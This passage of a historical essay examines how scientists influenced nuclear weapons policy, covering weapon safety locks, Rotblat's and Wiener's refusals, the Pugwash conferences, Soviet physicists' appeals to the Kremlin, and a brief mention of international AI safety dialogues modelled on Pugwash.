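Congress asked three physicists to investigate. Sidney Drell, the chairman, would lead JASON's study of nuclear testing five years later. John Foster had directed Livermore and suggested designs for locks in 1961. Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They reported in December 1990 that only 52 percent of the stockpile had strong and weak links and only 25 percent had the less sensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were more likely to explode by accident than designers had believed. The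 panel saw no technical reason to delay fixing the older weapons any further.

The panel also criticized the new Trident II submarine missile, whose warheads surrounded a rocket motor that could detonate. The Navy had chosen conventional explosives for these warheads in 1983 to get the longest range with a full load of eight. The panel estimated that the safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads, losing perhaps 10 percent of the range, or accepting a modestly smaller yield.

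### Sharing safety with rivals

An accident or unauthorized launch in the Soviet Union could have killed Americans too, so the United States had a selfish reason to make its rival's weapons safer. In a 2024 study of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when it did so. Hatz reports that Ding found the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most.

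The basic idea of a coded lock is easy to share. A Pentagon official described it in a public speech in December 1962, partly so that the Soviets would hear it. Helping another country install an advanced lock is much harder, because the lock is built into the weapon and each side may have to reveal secrets about weapon design. This is partly why the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with locks in the 1990s. Before two countries can share the more complex technologies, their specialists need to have worked together long enough to trust each other, which they can't arrange in the middle of a crisis.

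### Why this course worked, and what it left in place

The engineers had more concrete success than most scientists who tried to change policy. Kennedy's order came only eighteen months after Agnew's visit to Germany, partly because Sandia could show officials a working switch. The lock also gave the president more control over his own weapons, and the Joint Committee was already pressing for better custody. Iklé had recommended locks two years earlier without that support. Somebody would probably have proposed locks again, but Agnew very likely saved time by connecting the switch to the custody problem.

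Accident protection didn't give any powerful official more control. It cost money, and it required the services and the laboratories to admit that weapons already on alert were dangerous. Even with clearances, test results and a senior post, Peurifoy needed help from a senator and a newspaper to get the SRAM-A off the bombers.

A harder objection is that safer weapons made a large arsenal easier to keep. Sandia's 1959 study lends this some support, because it listed the danger that an accident might provoke a public reaction leading to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness and nuclear capability". Locks also removed Kennedy's reason for holding weapons back from the allies, and the number of American nuclear weapons in Europe rose to about 7,300 by 1971. The objection is weaker for strong and weak links, because the total American stockpile peaked around 1967, a decade before the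 first weapons with these links entered service.

Safety could also be an argument for getting rid of weapons. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, written after the Cold War by critics of the laboratories, reports that retiring weapons had resolved many of the Drell panel's concerns. The group thought the simplest ways to reduce the remaining risk were to change how the military deployed its weapons and to retire more of them.

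The laboratories had often lobbied for new designs, and they could also use safety to argue for them. After he retired, Peurifoy opposed several expensive programs to rebuild warheads because he thought they took the weapons too far from designs that had passed nuclear tests. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) quotes his list of claims that officials made to justify the spending, including "Safety must be improved." He challenged all of them.

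## Refusing weapons work and talking across borders: Rotblat and Pugwash

The engineers at Sandia accepted the arsenal and tried to make it less dangerous. A few scientists refused to work on weapons at all. They thought that scientists can't control what a government does with the weapons they build, as the Chicago dissenters had learned in 1945, but can at least decide whether to help build them.

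### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the bomb project because he thought an Allied bomb might deter Hitler from using one. At Los Alamos he lodged with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that General Groves came to dinner in March 1944 and said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the project was a betrayal of an ally. He wrote this some forty years later, but it fits Groves's sworn testimony in 1954 that he had seen Russia as the enemy almost from the start.

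When it became clear toward the end of 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, but he could easily disprove the rest, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless. The chief still ordered Rotblat not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. A box of his papers disappeared on the train to New York, and he sailed on Christmas Eve.

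Holdren's *Retrospective* calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat gathered from conversations before and after he left that many colleagues had stayed out of curiosity, to see whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

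His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Army tested less than seven months later. Because he had been ordered to keep quiet, his leaving could not start an argument among his colleagues either.

### Wiener's letter and the usual objection

During the war, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, developed a prototype for an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper. Wiener refused, and published his refusal in the *Atlantic Monthly* as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947).

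He wrote that Hiroshima had shown that giving out scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He said the bomb's makers had put unlimited power in the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He believed guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would do nothing to protect Americans. He also disliked military secrecy. He admitted that he was now censoring himself, but he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate".

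The usual objection to refusing is that someone else will do the work. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in an American Trotskyist newspaper, called Wiener's act honorable but of limited use, and thought his less scrupulous critics were more logical. Wiener had already conceded much of this. He knew the company could get the paper from the government if it tried hard enough, so he was protesting only "pro forma". But he did not want to take part in bombing defenseless people, even if others might. He also hoped the letter would help other scientists decide for themselves when they received similar requests. He did not expect to publish any future work that militarists could misuse, which was more practical because nobody could request a paper he had never written.

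The objection is strong against one person leaving a project of thousands, but weaker if that person has rare skills or if many people refuse together. It also gives little reason to stay. If another physicist would do the job equally well, the one who stays adds little to the weapon and needs some other reason to be there, such as a real chance of influencing its use.

Refusing was also easier for some people than others. Wiener had a secure professorship outside weapons work, and Rotblat could go back to a British university. A young chemist at Los Alamos in 1944 had much more to lose. Rotblat also wrote that he was not an absolute pacifist and couldn't guarantee he would act differently in a similar situation.

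### From the manifesto to the first meeting

Back in Britain, Rotblat moved into medical physics. He also helped found the Atomic Scientists Association and organized the Atom Train, a traveling exhibition on nuclear energy. Through this work he met the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted scientists from both sides of the Cold War to warn the world about the hydrogen bomb.

Russell was a firm anti-communist, but he worked on the warning with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who had rejected Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939 and was now a prominent communist. Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955. Eleven people signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, nine of them Nobel laureates. Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955, with Rotblat in the chair. Russell had feared a "damp squib", according to Pugwash's *Audio* (1955), but the world's press took great interest.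 The manifesto urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to "assemble in conference".

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that appeals to wealthy people to fund a meeting at first brought only refusals and small contributions. Then the shipowner Aristotle Onassis and the Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay for it if he could choose the place. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in July 1957 at his lodge in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the conferences their name.

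Twenty-two scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, attended the first Pugwash conference in 1957, according to *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020). The closing statement had signatories from ten countries, including China, Poland and Japan (Pugwash, *Statement of International Meeting*, 1957). Mark Oliphant and Eugene Rabinowitch signed it, and Leo Szilard also attended. That August, Szilard wrote about how much he valued the informal talks, in which a man could listen and answer with "a frown or a smile" (*Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*).

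A small committee ran the later conferences and kept tight control of the guest list. One invitation did not guarantee another. Participants spoke as individuals, and nobody was supposed to reveal afterwards who had said what. The committee preferred good hotels with small rooms for private talks, and it filled the program with picnics, concerts and walks. It also eased out people it found troublesome. By the early 1960s these included Russell, the chemist Linus Pauling and Szilard, three of the best-known campaigners against the arms race.

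### Why access at home mattered

The early conferences produced long public declarations, which bound no government. Participants could have more influence by talking to officials after they went home. Alexander Topchiev, a leading Soviet member of the committee, had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat and Rabinowitch had no comparable links in London or Washington, where officials were suspicious of them. They therefore needed colleagues closer to government.

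Kraft and Sachse see the Moscow conference of late 1960 as a turning point, after which Western governments began to find the meetings useful. Jerome Wiesner, who attended, became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who consulted for the government, also went to conferences in the 1960s.

Rotblat had refused weapons work, but Pugwash, which he ran from 1959 to 1973, depended on people who had done it. A conference of refusers could have agreed on almost everything, but few officials would have asked about its conclusions.

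### Automatic seismic stations

In 1962 the test-ban talks were stuck on how many inspections it would take to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Three American and three Soviet scientists who attended a Pugwash conference that year proposed "black boxes", sealed automatic seismographs placed inside each country's territory. A station close to a disturbance records a clearer signal than a distant one, and the seal would show whether the host country had tampered with the instruments. Other countries could then identify the cause of more tremors without sending inspectors.

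A November 1962 news report in the archive Papers Past describes the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, answering questions about the proposal in Parliament. By 19 December the Soviet government had offered to place three black boxes on its territory and let international staff visit them, according to Hansard (1962), the record of British parliamentary debates. This is good evidence that an idea from Pugwash reached the Soviet leadership within months.

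The black boxes, Pugwash's best-known technical idea, didn't lead to an agreement, however. British ministers said that the boxes would help but could not identify every tremor, so some inspections would still be necessary. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that the two sides still disagreed early in 1963 about how many. In Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*, one member of Parliament suggested nine or ten automatic stations in exchange for fewer inspections. The treaty that followed in August did not cover underground tests, so the boxes were not needed and went unused. Pugwash may still have improved the mood of the talks.

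### Missile defense

In the mid-1960s many Soviet officials saw no harm in missile defense, reasoning that an interceptor protects people and threatens nobody. American scientists argued against this at Pugwash meetings and in a smaller US–Soviet study group that grew out of the Moscow conference. If one country can shoot down half the missiles fired at it, its rival can cancel the advantage by building twice as many, and because missiles take years to build, the rival will start before it knows how well the defense works. A weak defense may also look like preparation for a surprise attack, because although it could not stop a full strike, it might stop the few missiles the other side had left to fire back.

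In June 1967, President Johnson and Robert McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to accept limits on missile defenses, and he refused. Five years later, Moscow signed the ABM Treaty. Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the negotiations directly credited Pugwash, and Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* says a change of position contributed to the treaty.

But Kosygin's answer shows that several years of these conversations had not yet persuaded Soviet leaders. After 1967 the United States began building a defense of its own, which gave them a practical reason to want limits, whatever they thought of the theory. The scientists probably helped Moscow understand why a treaty would serve its interests, but it is much harder to show that the treaty depended on them.

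### The Vietnam back channel

The third case began at a Pugwash meeting in Paris in June 1967, where Kissinger and others discussed how to get the United States and North Vietnam talking. Herbert Marcovitch, a French biologist active in Pugwash, agreed to go to Hanoi with his friend Raymond Aubrac, who had once hosted Ho Chi Minh at his home. In July they saw Ho and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, who told them that talks could begin if the United States stopped its bombing.

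With Johnson's approval, Kissinger gave the two Frenchmen an American offer in August. The United States would stop bombing the North on the understanding that productive talks would follow promptly, and it would assume that Hanoi would not take advantage of the pause. American aircraft bombed Hanoi heavily just as the pair were trying to return. North Vietnam refused them visas, and messages went through its representative in Paris until the channel closed in October.

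American government records document this case in detail and leave little doubt that Pugwash contacts carried a real offer between two countries at war. Johnson made the offer's terms public in a speech in San Antonio that September. But the channel did not bring about talks, which began only in May 1968, after Johnson had cut back the bombing and announced that he would not run again.

Pugwash's influence is hard to measure, partly because its leaders avoided putting sensitive matters on paper. Many claims of influence also come from people who needed to show results. For example, in a report cited by ISSF, a forum for historians' reviews, the head of the Soviet group tried to justify continued government support. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book on the organization, describe its "modest impact on world politics", which fits these three cases fairly well.

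### Suspicion in the West

Communist governments chose delegates they considered reliable, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Western intelligence services also took an interest, as they did in most meetings with Soviet scientists. Pugwash's leaders knew that people associated the conferences with spying. One founder, the physicist Eric Burhop, stepped back because he feared his left-wing reputation would hurt the organization.

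The fiercest attack came from the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, whose staff published a 139-page analysis in 1961, and FAS reprinted its conclusions. The staff argued that Moscow used the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy. They said the Soviet delegates were disciplined Party representatives with far more political and military experience than the Americans, who came only as individuals and did not understand whom they were dealing with. They also complained of a "veil of secrecy", since the organizers had sent the full proceedings to Khrushchev but never published them. The subcommittee returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964).

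The staff were right that the Soviet delegates were not independent. But because the delegates reported to the Kremlin, they could also take American arguments there, and the Soviet position on missile defense moved toward the American scientists' view. The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss. Privacy let people speak freely, but it also kept voters and most other scientists from judging what a small, self-selected group was telling their governments.

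Suspicion also cost Pugwash money. Eaton praised Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and liked to speak for the conferences. That September he told the press that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department had barred Chinese physicists. In *Patronage Impossible*, Sachse describes this as the last straw, and the scientists soon broke with him. The American group wanted $50,000 for 1963, but in most years it managed on about half its budget. The Ford Foundation began giving substantial help in the mid-1960s.

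### The Nobel Prize and the AI dialogues

In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for trying to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world politics and, eventually, to get rid of the weapons. The Nobel Committee honored their persistence more than any single result. Mikhail Gorbachev had told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists were crucial in turning him against nuclear weapons, though they were only part of a much larger antinuclear movement that influenced him.

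Some AI scientists have taken Pugwash as a model. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* opens its account of a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western researchers in Venice with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. The meeting was one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. At the fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, the signatories of a declaration warned that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year (Tsinghua IIIS, *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, 2026). They also want a legal compact requiring the most capable models to be tested before release (full text in Tsinghua AIR, 2026). In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start official talks on AI (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety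 Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). A commentary from Xiao's research center, Tsinghua CISS, argues that the main obstacle is now political, because experts have already discussed many of the technical questions in these unofficial dialogues.

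## Soviet physicists and the Kremlin

Soviet physicists couldn't found a federation, lobby a legislature or contradict an official in a magazine, as American scientists could after 1945. Under Stalin, a scientist who offended the wrong person could lose his laboratory or his life. But they could write to the leaders, who badly wanted nuclear weapons and so had some reason to read the letters.

The evidence for what this achieved is thinner than on the American side. David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is the leading history of the early Soviet program, had to rely heavily on memoirs. In the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project (1994), he warned that memoirists tend to inflate their own roles and that Soviet ones also censored themselves. A 1988 volume of recollections of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, never mentions Lavrenti Beria,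 the police chief who ran it.

### Kapitsa against Beria

Pyotr Kapitsa had worked at Cambridge for thirteen years when the Soviet government stopped him from leaving after a visit home in 1934. It built him an institute in Moscow, and he began writing frank letters to Stalin and other leaders, mostly about research and industry. During the purges he defended arrested colleagues and helped save the life of the theorist Lev Landau.

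In August 1945 Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria to build the bomb, with Kapitsa and Kurchatov as its only scientists. *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (Kozhevnikov 1991) quotes the two letters in which Kapitsa asked Stalin to release him. On 3 October he wrote that emperors had once had a patriarch beside them, that scientists should now have a similar place, and that men like Beria should "begin to learn more respect for scientists". On 25 November he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton but doesn't understand the score. He wanted scientists to countersign administrators' orders, and he wanted the project to concentrate on one route to the bomb instead of several.

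Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December. Kurchatov's notes on a meeting with Stalin the next month record doubts about whether Kapitsa and several other physicists were working for the good of the country. In the spring of 1946, a state commission approved Kapitsa's latest machine for making industrial oxygen, with a few reservations. The government then ordered a broader review and added three engineers to the commission whom Kapitsa considered opponents. This time the commission found against him, and by the end of August he had lost his post in the oxygen industry and his institute. He did small experiments at his country house and got the institute back only in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest. Kozhevnikov thinks Beria probably arranged the dismissal, though no document proves it.

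Kapitsa's letters of 1945 contain no objection to the bomb, though many people later believed that he had refused to work on it. Khrushchev encouraged this belief in memoirs that TIME excerpted, recalling that Kapitsa had turned down military research because it was secret and scientists, like artists, want people to talk about their work. In the letters, Kapitsa asked for a quicker and cheaper way to make a bomb, and complained that he felt responsible for the project without having the power to run it his way. Kozhevnikov concludes that he was trying to gain more control, and notes that after his fall he tried to interest the leaders in the military uses of his new research.

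Kapitsa's technical advice was also easy to ignore. Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviets a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Kurchatov used it as the basis for the first Soviet one. Stalin could therefore do without Kapitsa, but not easily without Beria, who controlled the intelligence, much of the industry and the prison labor.

### Did the bomb save Soviet physics?

In August 1948 the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had genetics condemned as a false science. Soviet physicists had reason to fear that they were next. That winter the Ministry of Higher Education and the Academy of Sciences began to prepare a national conference on physics. Its organizing committee held 41 long sessions, at which speakers accused prominent physicists of philosophical "idealism" and of deferring to the West. The conference was due to open on 21 March 1949 with about 600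 participants, but it never took place.

According to a story physicists have long told, Beria asked Kurchatov whether quantum mechanics and relativity should be abandoned, and Kurchatov answered that the bomb depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who called off the conference. Stalin said "Leave them in peace," according to The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of Holloway's book. In the full version of the story, he added that they could always shoot the physicists later.

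Holloway accepts the story, and some evidence fits it. The committee's attacks spared people who worked on the bomb. A TIME article from the period also said that the government had left physicists alone because it needed them for the bomb, but reported that this protection now seemed to be ending.

Kozhevnikov believed in 1991 that Kurchatov had probably intervened, but he changed his mind after more work in the archives. In *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), published under the spelling Kojevnikov, he reports that no document supports the story. Kurchatov had not yet tested a bomb, so his position was not very secure. The Communist Party's Secretariat postponed the conference indefinitely on 9 April, apparently without Stalin or Beria. Kozhevnikov suspects a quiet maneuver by Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy, who had signed the earlier proposals for the conference but not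 the last one.

Kojevnikov also doubts that the conference would have done to physics what Lysenko did to genetics. The dispute was largely a feud between physicists at Moscow University and better-placed rivals in the Academy. The draft resolution condemned Landau, Kapitsa and others by name and asked for more money for the universities, but it did not ban any theory. Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, similarly suggested that physics escaped in the 1930s because it had brave defenders and no equivalent of Lysenko.

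The lack of a document doesn't settle the matter, since Stalin and Beria could have talked without leaving a record. The bomb very likely gave leading physicists some general protection. But the story that it stopped the conference is based on recollections, and physicists had a motive for repeating it, because it gave their work on the bomb a second, nobler purpose.

### Kurchatov's warning in 1954

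On 1 March 1954 the United States tested Bravo, a 15-megaton bomb whose fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. By the end of the month Kurchatov and three other senior scientists in the Soviet project had drafted an article about the danger of nuclear war. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok found the draft in the Communist Party's archives and describe it in the Cold War International History Project's bulletin.

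Kurchatov's group, which was building the Soviet weapons, wrote that hydrogen bombs could be made almost unlimited in size and that defense against them was practically impossible. They warned that wind would carry the radioactive debris around the world, and rain and snow would bring it down. They thought that about a hundred hydrogen bombs would make life impossible everywhere. That number was far too low, but the general warning was sound.

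They presented the article as a reply to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan, under which the nuclear powers would contribute material to an international pool for civilian use. They objected that power reactors also produce plutonium, so the plan might spread the means of making bombs. Answering Eisenhower gave the leadership a patriotic reason to publish the warning. Their minister, Vyacheslav Malyshev, sent the draft to Khrushchev on 1 April and suggested printing it under the names of well-known scientists outside the project.

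The physicists' request came at a bad time. Georgy Malenkov, the head of the government, had said on 12 March that a war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". According to TIME's *The Cold War*, Soviet citizens had always heard that such a war would destroy only capitalism. Khrushchev and the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, were competing with Malenkov for power and used the speech against him. One or both presumably blocked the physicists' article. In April Malenkov publicly retracted his statement. At a party meeting in January 1955, Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone was going to die, and suggested supplying people with coffins. Malenkov lost his post the next month.

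Khrushchev then adopted much of the view he had attacked. In July 1955 his defense minister, Georgy Zhukov, told Eisenhower in Geneva that he personally favored getting rid of nuclear weapons. The next year a party congress dropped the doctrine that another world war was inevitable.

Smirnov and Zubok infer that the physicists' warnings had reached the leaders. That may be right, but Malenkov gave his speech more than two weeks before the draft was finished, so someone would have had to tell him its contents early. The leaders also had other sources of information. The Bravo test had been reported around the world, and Zhukov had supervised an exercise in 1954 in which soldiers fought a mock battle after a real nuclear explosion. The physicists probably helped to persuade Khrushchev, but he accepted the idea openly only after it was no longer useful to a rival.

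### Sakharov's estimate of the harm from testing

In 1957 Kurchatov suggested that Andrei Sakharov write about the radiation from the "clean" bomb that Teller was promoting in Washington. The resulting paper, Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, estimated the harm in four steps:

1. A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether its energy comes from fission or fusion. Nitrogen in the air captures most of them and turns into carbon-14, half of which is still there after about 5,600 years.
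2. Cosmic rays make the same isotope naturally. From its natural rate of production and its concentration in living things, Sakharov worked out that the carbon-14 from one megaton would eventually produce about 4.5 million decays in every gram of carbon.
3. Carbon makes up about 18 percent of the body's weight. The total dose, spread over all the generations alive while the carbon-14 decays, comes to about 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens.
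4. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose, and that one roentgen causes about three serious cases of cancer, hereditary disease or other illness per 10,000 people. He expected a future population of 30 billion.

Sakharov calculated 6,600 victims per megaton, close to the 6,750 obtained by multiplying 30 billion by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴. Including strontium and cesium from ordinary bombs raised his estimate to about 10,000 per megaton. He estimated that the tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, which implied half a million victims.

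Sakharov knew that no one could ever trace a particular death to a nuclear test. He thought this made testing worse, because no one could punish the crime and future generations could not defend themselves. He rejected the comparison with car accidents, since cars raise living standards and harm people only when someone is careless, whereas every test is certain to do damage.

The estimate has held up surprisingly well. Von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, scales it up to the 440 megatons that all countries had exploded in the atmosphere by 1980 and gets about 3 million victims. Modern figures for dose and cancer risk give between 1.3 and 5.2 million. Sakharov overestimated future population and underestimated the risk of cancer, and these two errors largely cancelled out. The main assumption, that even tiny doses do proportional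 harm, is still standard, but nobody can check it against these cases because they won't be detectable among the cancers that people get anyway.

Khrushchev personally approved the publication of Sakharov's articles on fallout. They suited him, since he had announced a halt to Soviet tests that March and wanted the Americans to follow. When the Americans kept testing, he decided to resume. Sakharov writes in his *Memoirs* (1990) that he persuaded Kurchatov to fly to Yalta in September and argue against resuming. Khrushchev rejected the argument, and Soviet tests began again within weeks.

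### From the note to Khrushchev to the partial test ban

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons at the end of 1958. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting of nuclear scientists that Soviet tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note saying that new tests would mainly help the Americans and would endanger the talks on a test ban. Khrushchev put the note in his pocket. At the meal afterwards, he told Sakharov in front of everyone to leave politics to the politicians. Khrushchev said he would "be a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov, according to a passage from Sakharov's *Memoirs* quoted by von Hippel.

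Sakharov went back to work, still believing that Soviet weapons had to balance American ones. He helped design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded over the Arctic on 30 October. The shock wave went around the earth three times. By Sakharov's own method, the carbon-14 from the explosion would eventually harm about 330,000 people.

In 1962 the two Soviet weapons laboratories had each prepared a very powerful device of nearly the same design. Sakharov thought that testing both was pointless and, given the fallout, criminal. He argued for weeks with Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge, and threatened to resign. In September he reached Khrushchev by telephone in Central Asia. Khrushchev asked a colleague to look into the matter, but the ministry moved the test forward and the second device went off before anyone intervened. Sakharov later wrote that he put his head down on his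 desk and wept. He was right on a technical question in his own field and could reach the head of government, but a minister could still defeat him by changing the test date.

Sakharov had better luck that year with another idea. The test-ban talks were still stalled over inspections for underground tests. A colleague, Viktor Adamsky, reminded him that Eisenhower had once suggested leaving those tests out. Sakharov took the suggestion to Slavsky, who passed it on, and in 1963 the Soviet Union accepted a treaty along these lines. Von Hippel writes that this time the leadership listened. This request was easier to grant because Western governments had already offered such a treaty and Soviet laboratories could go on testing underground. Sakharov probably helped officials notice the Western offer.

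### The 1967 letter and the 1968 essay

In July 1967, a month after Kosygin had refused an American proposal to limit missile defenses, Sakharov sent the party leadership a secret letter urging it to accept. He made much the same case as the American scientists at Pugwash. He also asked to publish an article to show Americans that Soviet scientists agreed with them. The leaders did not take his advice or let him publish, and nothing suggests that his letter led to the ABM Treaty five years later.

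Sakharov had given up on official channels by the spring of 1968, when he finished a long essay, *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*. In it he repeated the case against missile defense. He also argued that the two blocs had to cooperate to avoid nuclear war, and that a country without free debate could not recognize its own mistakes. Readers passed typed copies from hand to hand, and *The New York Times* printed the text in July. The government removed him from secret work within weeks. In January 1980, after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan, it exiled him to the closed city of Gorky.

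Going public gave Sakharov a worldwide audience but ended what influence he still had in the Kremlin. Kapitsa kept his criticism to science and science policy after his return. Kozhevnikov notes that Kapitsa did not support Sakharov's opinions but refused to sign the academicians' letter condemning Sakharov. In November 1980 Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, asking that Sakharov be allowed to work in peace, but Sakharov remained in Gorky for another six years.

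### Velikhov, Sagdeev and Gorbachev

The physicists who finally had a large effect on Soviet arms policy were insiders. Evgeny Velikhov was a vice president of the Academy and had worked on lasers with military uses. Roald Sagdeev directed the Space Research Institute. Two months after Reagan's Star Wars speech in 1983, they helped set up a committee of Soviet scientists against the nuclear threat, with Velikhov as chairman. The authorities had approved it, and it was useful for propaganda, but its members also did serious analysis and had regular contact with American physicists, both directly and through Pugwash.

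Soviet weapons designers wanted to answer SDI with a similar program. Velikhov and Sagdeev's group advised against it. They calculated that the Soviet Union could defeat space weapons much more cheaply by adding missiles and decoys, making its rockets burn faster, or attacking the satellites. American critics of SDI made the same points, which helped the Soviet group argue that the system wouldn't work and wasn't worth copying.

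Mikhail Gorbachev took Velikhov on a visit to London in December 1984, three months before becoming Soviet leader. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that Soviet nuclear tests would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Velikhov's group and foreign campaigners, including an international physicians' movement, had been pressing for such a step. Reagan refused to join in, arguing in part that nobody could verify a ban.

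Velikhov then offered to let foreigners check. In May 1986 the Academy signed an agreement with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran had helped plan the project. The agreement allowed American seismologists to set up instruments at three places around the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and gave Soviet scientists similar access near the Nevada site. The Soviet military disliked having Americans so close to a secret installation, and Velikhov needed Gorbachev's backing to overrule it. The first station was running by July, less than two months after the agreement, whereas the black boxes of 1962 were never used.

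The seismologists found that the hard rock of Kazakhstan carried high-frequency vibrations unusually well, so nearby stations should be able to detect quite small explosions. But they had no Soviet tests to record during the moratorium, and when testing resumed in February 1987, the Soviet government made them switch off their instruments for each explosion. The project was therefore a weak test of verification in practice, but it had more effect politically. It undercut the claim that Moscow would never accept monitors, and in August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to stop most American tests if the Soviets did the same and allowed monitoring. House members dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit that October.

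Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in December 1986 and told him he could return to Moscow. At a forum there in February, Sakharov called SDI a "Maginot line in space" and urged the government to stop making missile cuts conditional on limits to SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped that condition for missiles in Europe. Velikhov, Sagdeev and some of Gorbachev's political aides had given similar advice, so it's impossible to say whose argument persuaded him. He didn't follow the scientists' advice completely. Soviet designers kept working on space weapons, and in May 1987 they launched a large prototype of a laser platform, which failed to reach orbit.

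Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a history of the contacts between Soviet and Western scientists and campaigners, explains why their ideas succeeded so suddenly. American scientists could influence policy through Congress, the press and the agencies, but so could their opponents. Soviet scientists had to reach the top leader or someone close to him. This was very hard, but a leader who agreed could stop testing or invite foreign seismologists without winning a vote.

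Khrushchev had also heard from physicists, but he usually dismissed them. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons and had to answer generals who said that cuts were dangerous. The physicists gave him technical reasons to think the cuts were safe and, through the seismic stations, a practical way to show the West that he was serious. He would probably have sought arms control without them, but he might have moved more slowly or insisted for longer on limits to SDI. Their influence also depended on his power. Evangelista points out that as Gorbachev opened up Soviet politics, the officers and weapons designers who opposed arms control could lobby too, and the reformers found it harder to prevail.

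## Did access change decisions?

Gorbachev already wanted to spend less on weapons when Velikhov and Sagdeev told him it was safe to do so, so it is hard to say how much their advice mattered. Most of the American cases have the same problem. Presidents listen more readily to advisers who agree with them, and officials often choose advisers who share their aims.

In his memoirs, Arthur Compton, a member of the 1945 scientific panel, recalled asking General Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that mankind came first, but challenged Compton to name an agency that could do more for mankind than the United States. Compton thought this made Groves a classic patriot, and CERN Courier takes the passage as a sign that Compton sympathized with the government's goals. If so, his panel's agreement with the Interim Committee is weak evidence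 that the panel influenced it.

To judge whether the scientists changed a decision, we need to know what the decision-maker leaned towards beforehand, what the scientists added, and whether something else would have produced the same result. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on expert influence, recommends a similar method of tracing what the experts did, then looking for other explanations and for plausible outcomes that the experts ruled out.

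The table below rates the scientists' influence as strong if the decision would probably have gone the other way, or come much later, without them. Influence is partial if they changed the timing or terms, or were one of several causes that are hard to separate. It is absent if the result would probably have been the same without them.

| Decision | Scientists' influence | Main rival explanation |
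|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt expands the bomb project, 1941–42 | Strong | The approach of war made officials readier to pay for new weapons |
| The United States bombs two Japanese cities without a demonstration, 1945 | Absent | Officials had long assumed they would use the bomb |
| Congress puts civilians in charge of atomic energy, 1946 | Partial | McMahon and other politicians had their own reasons to oppose the Army's bill |
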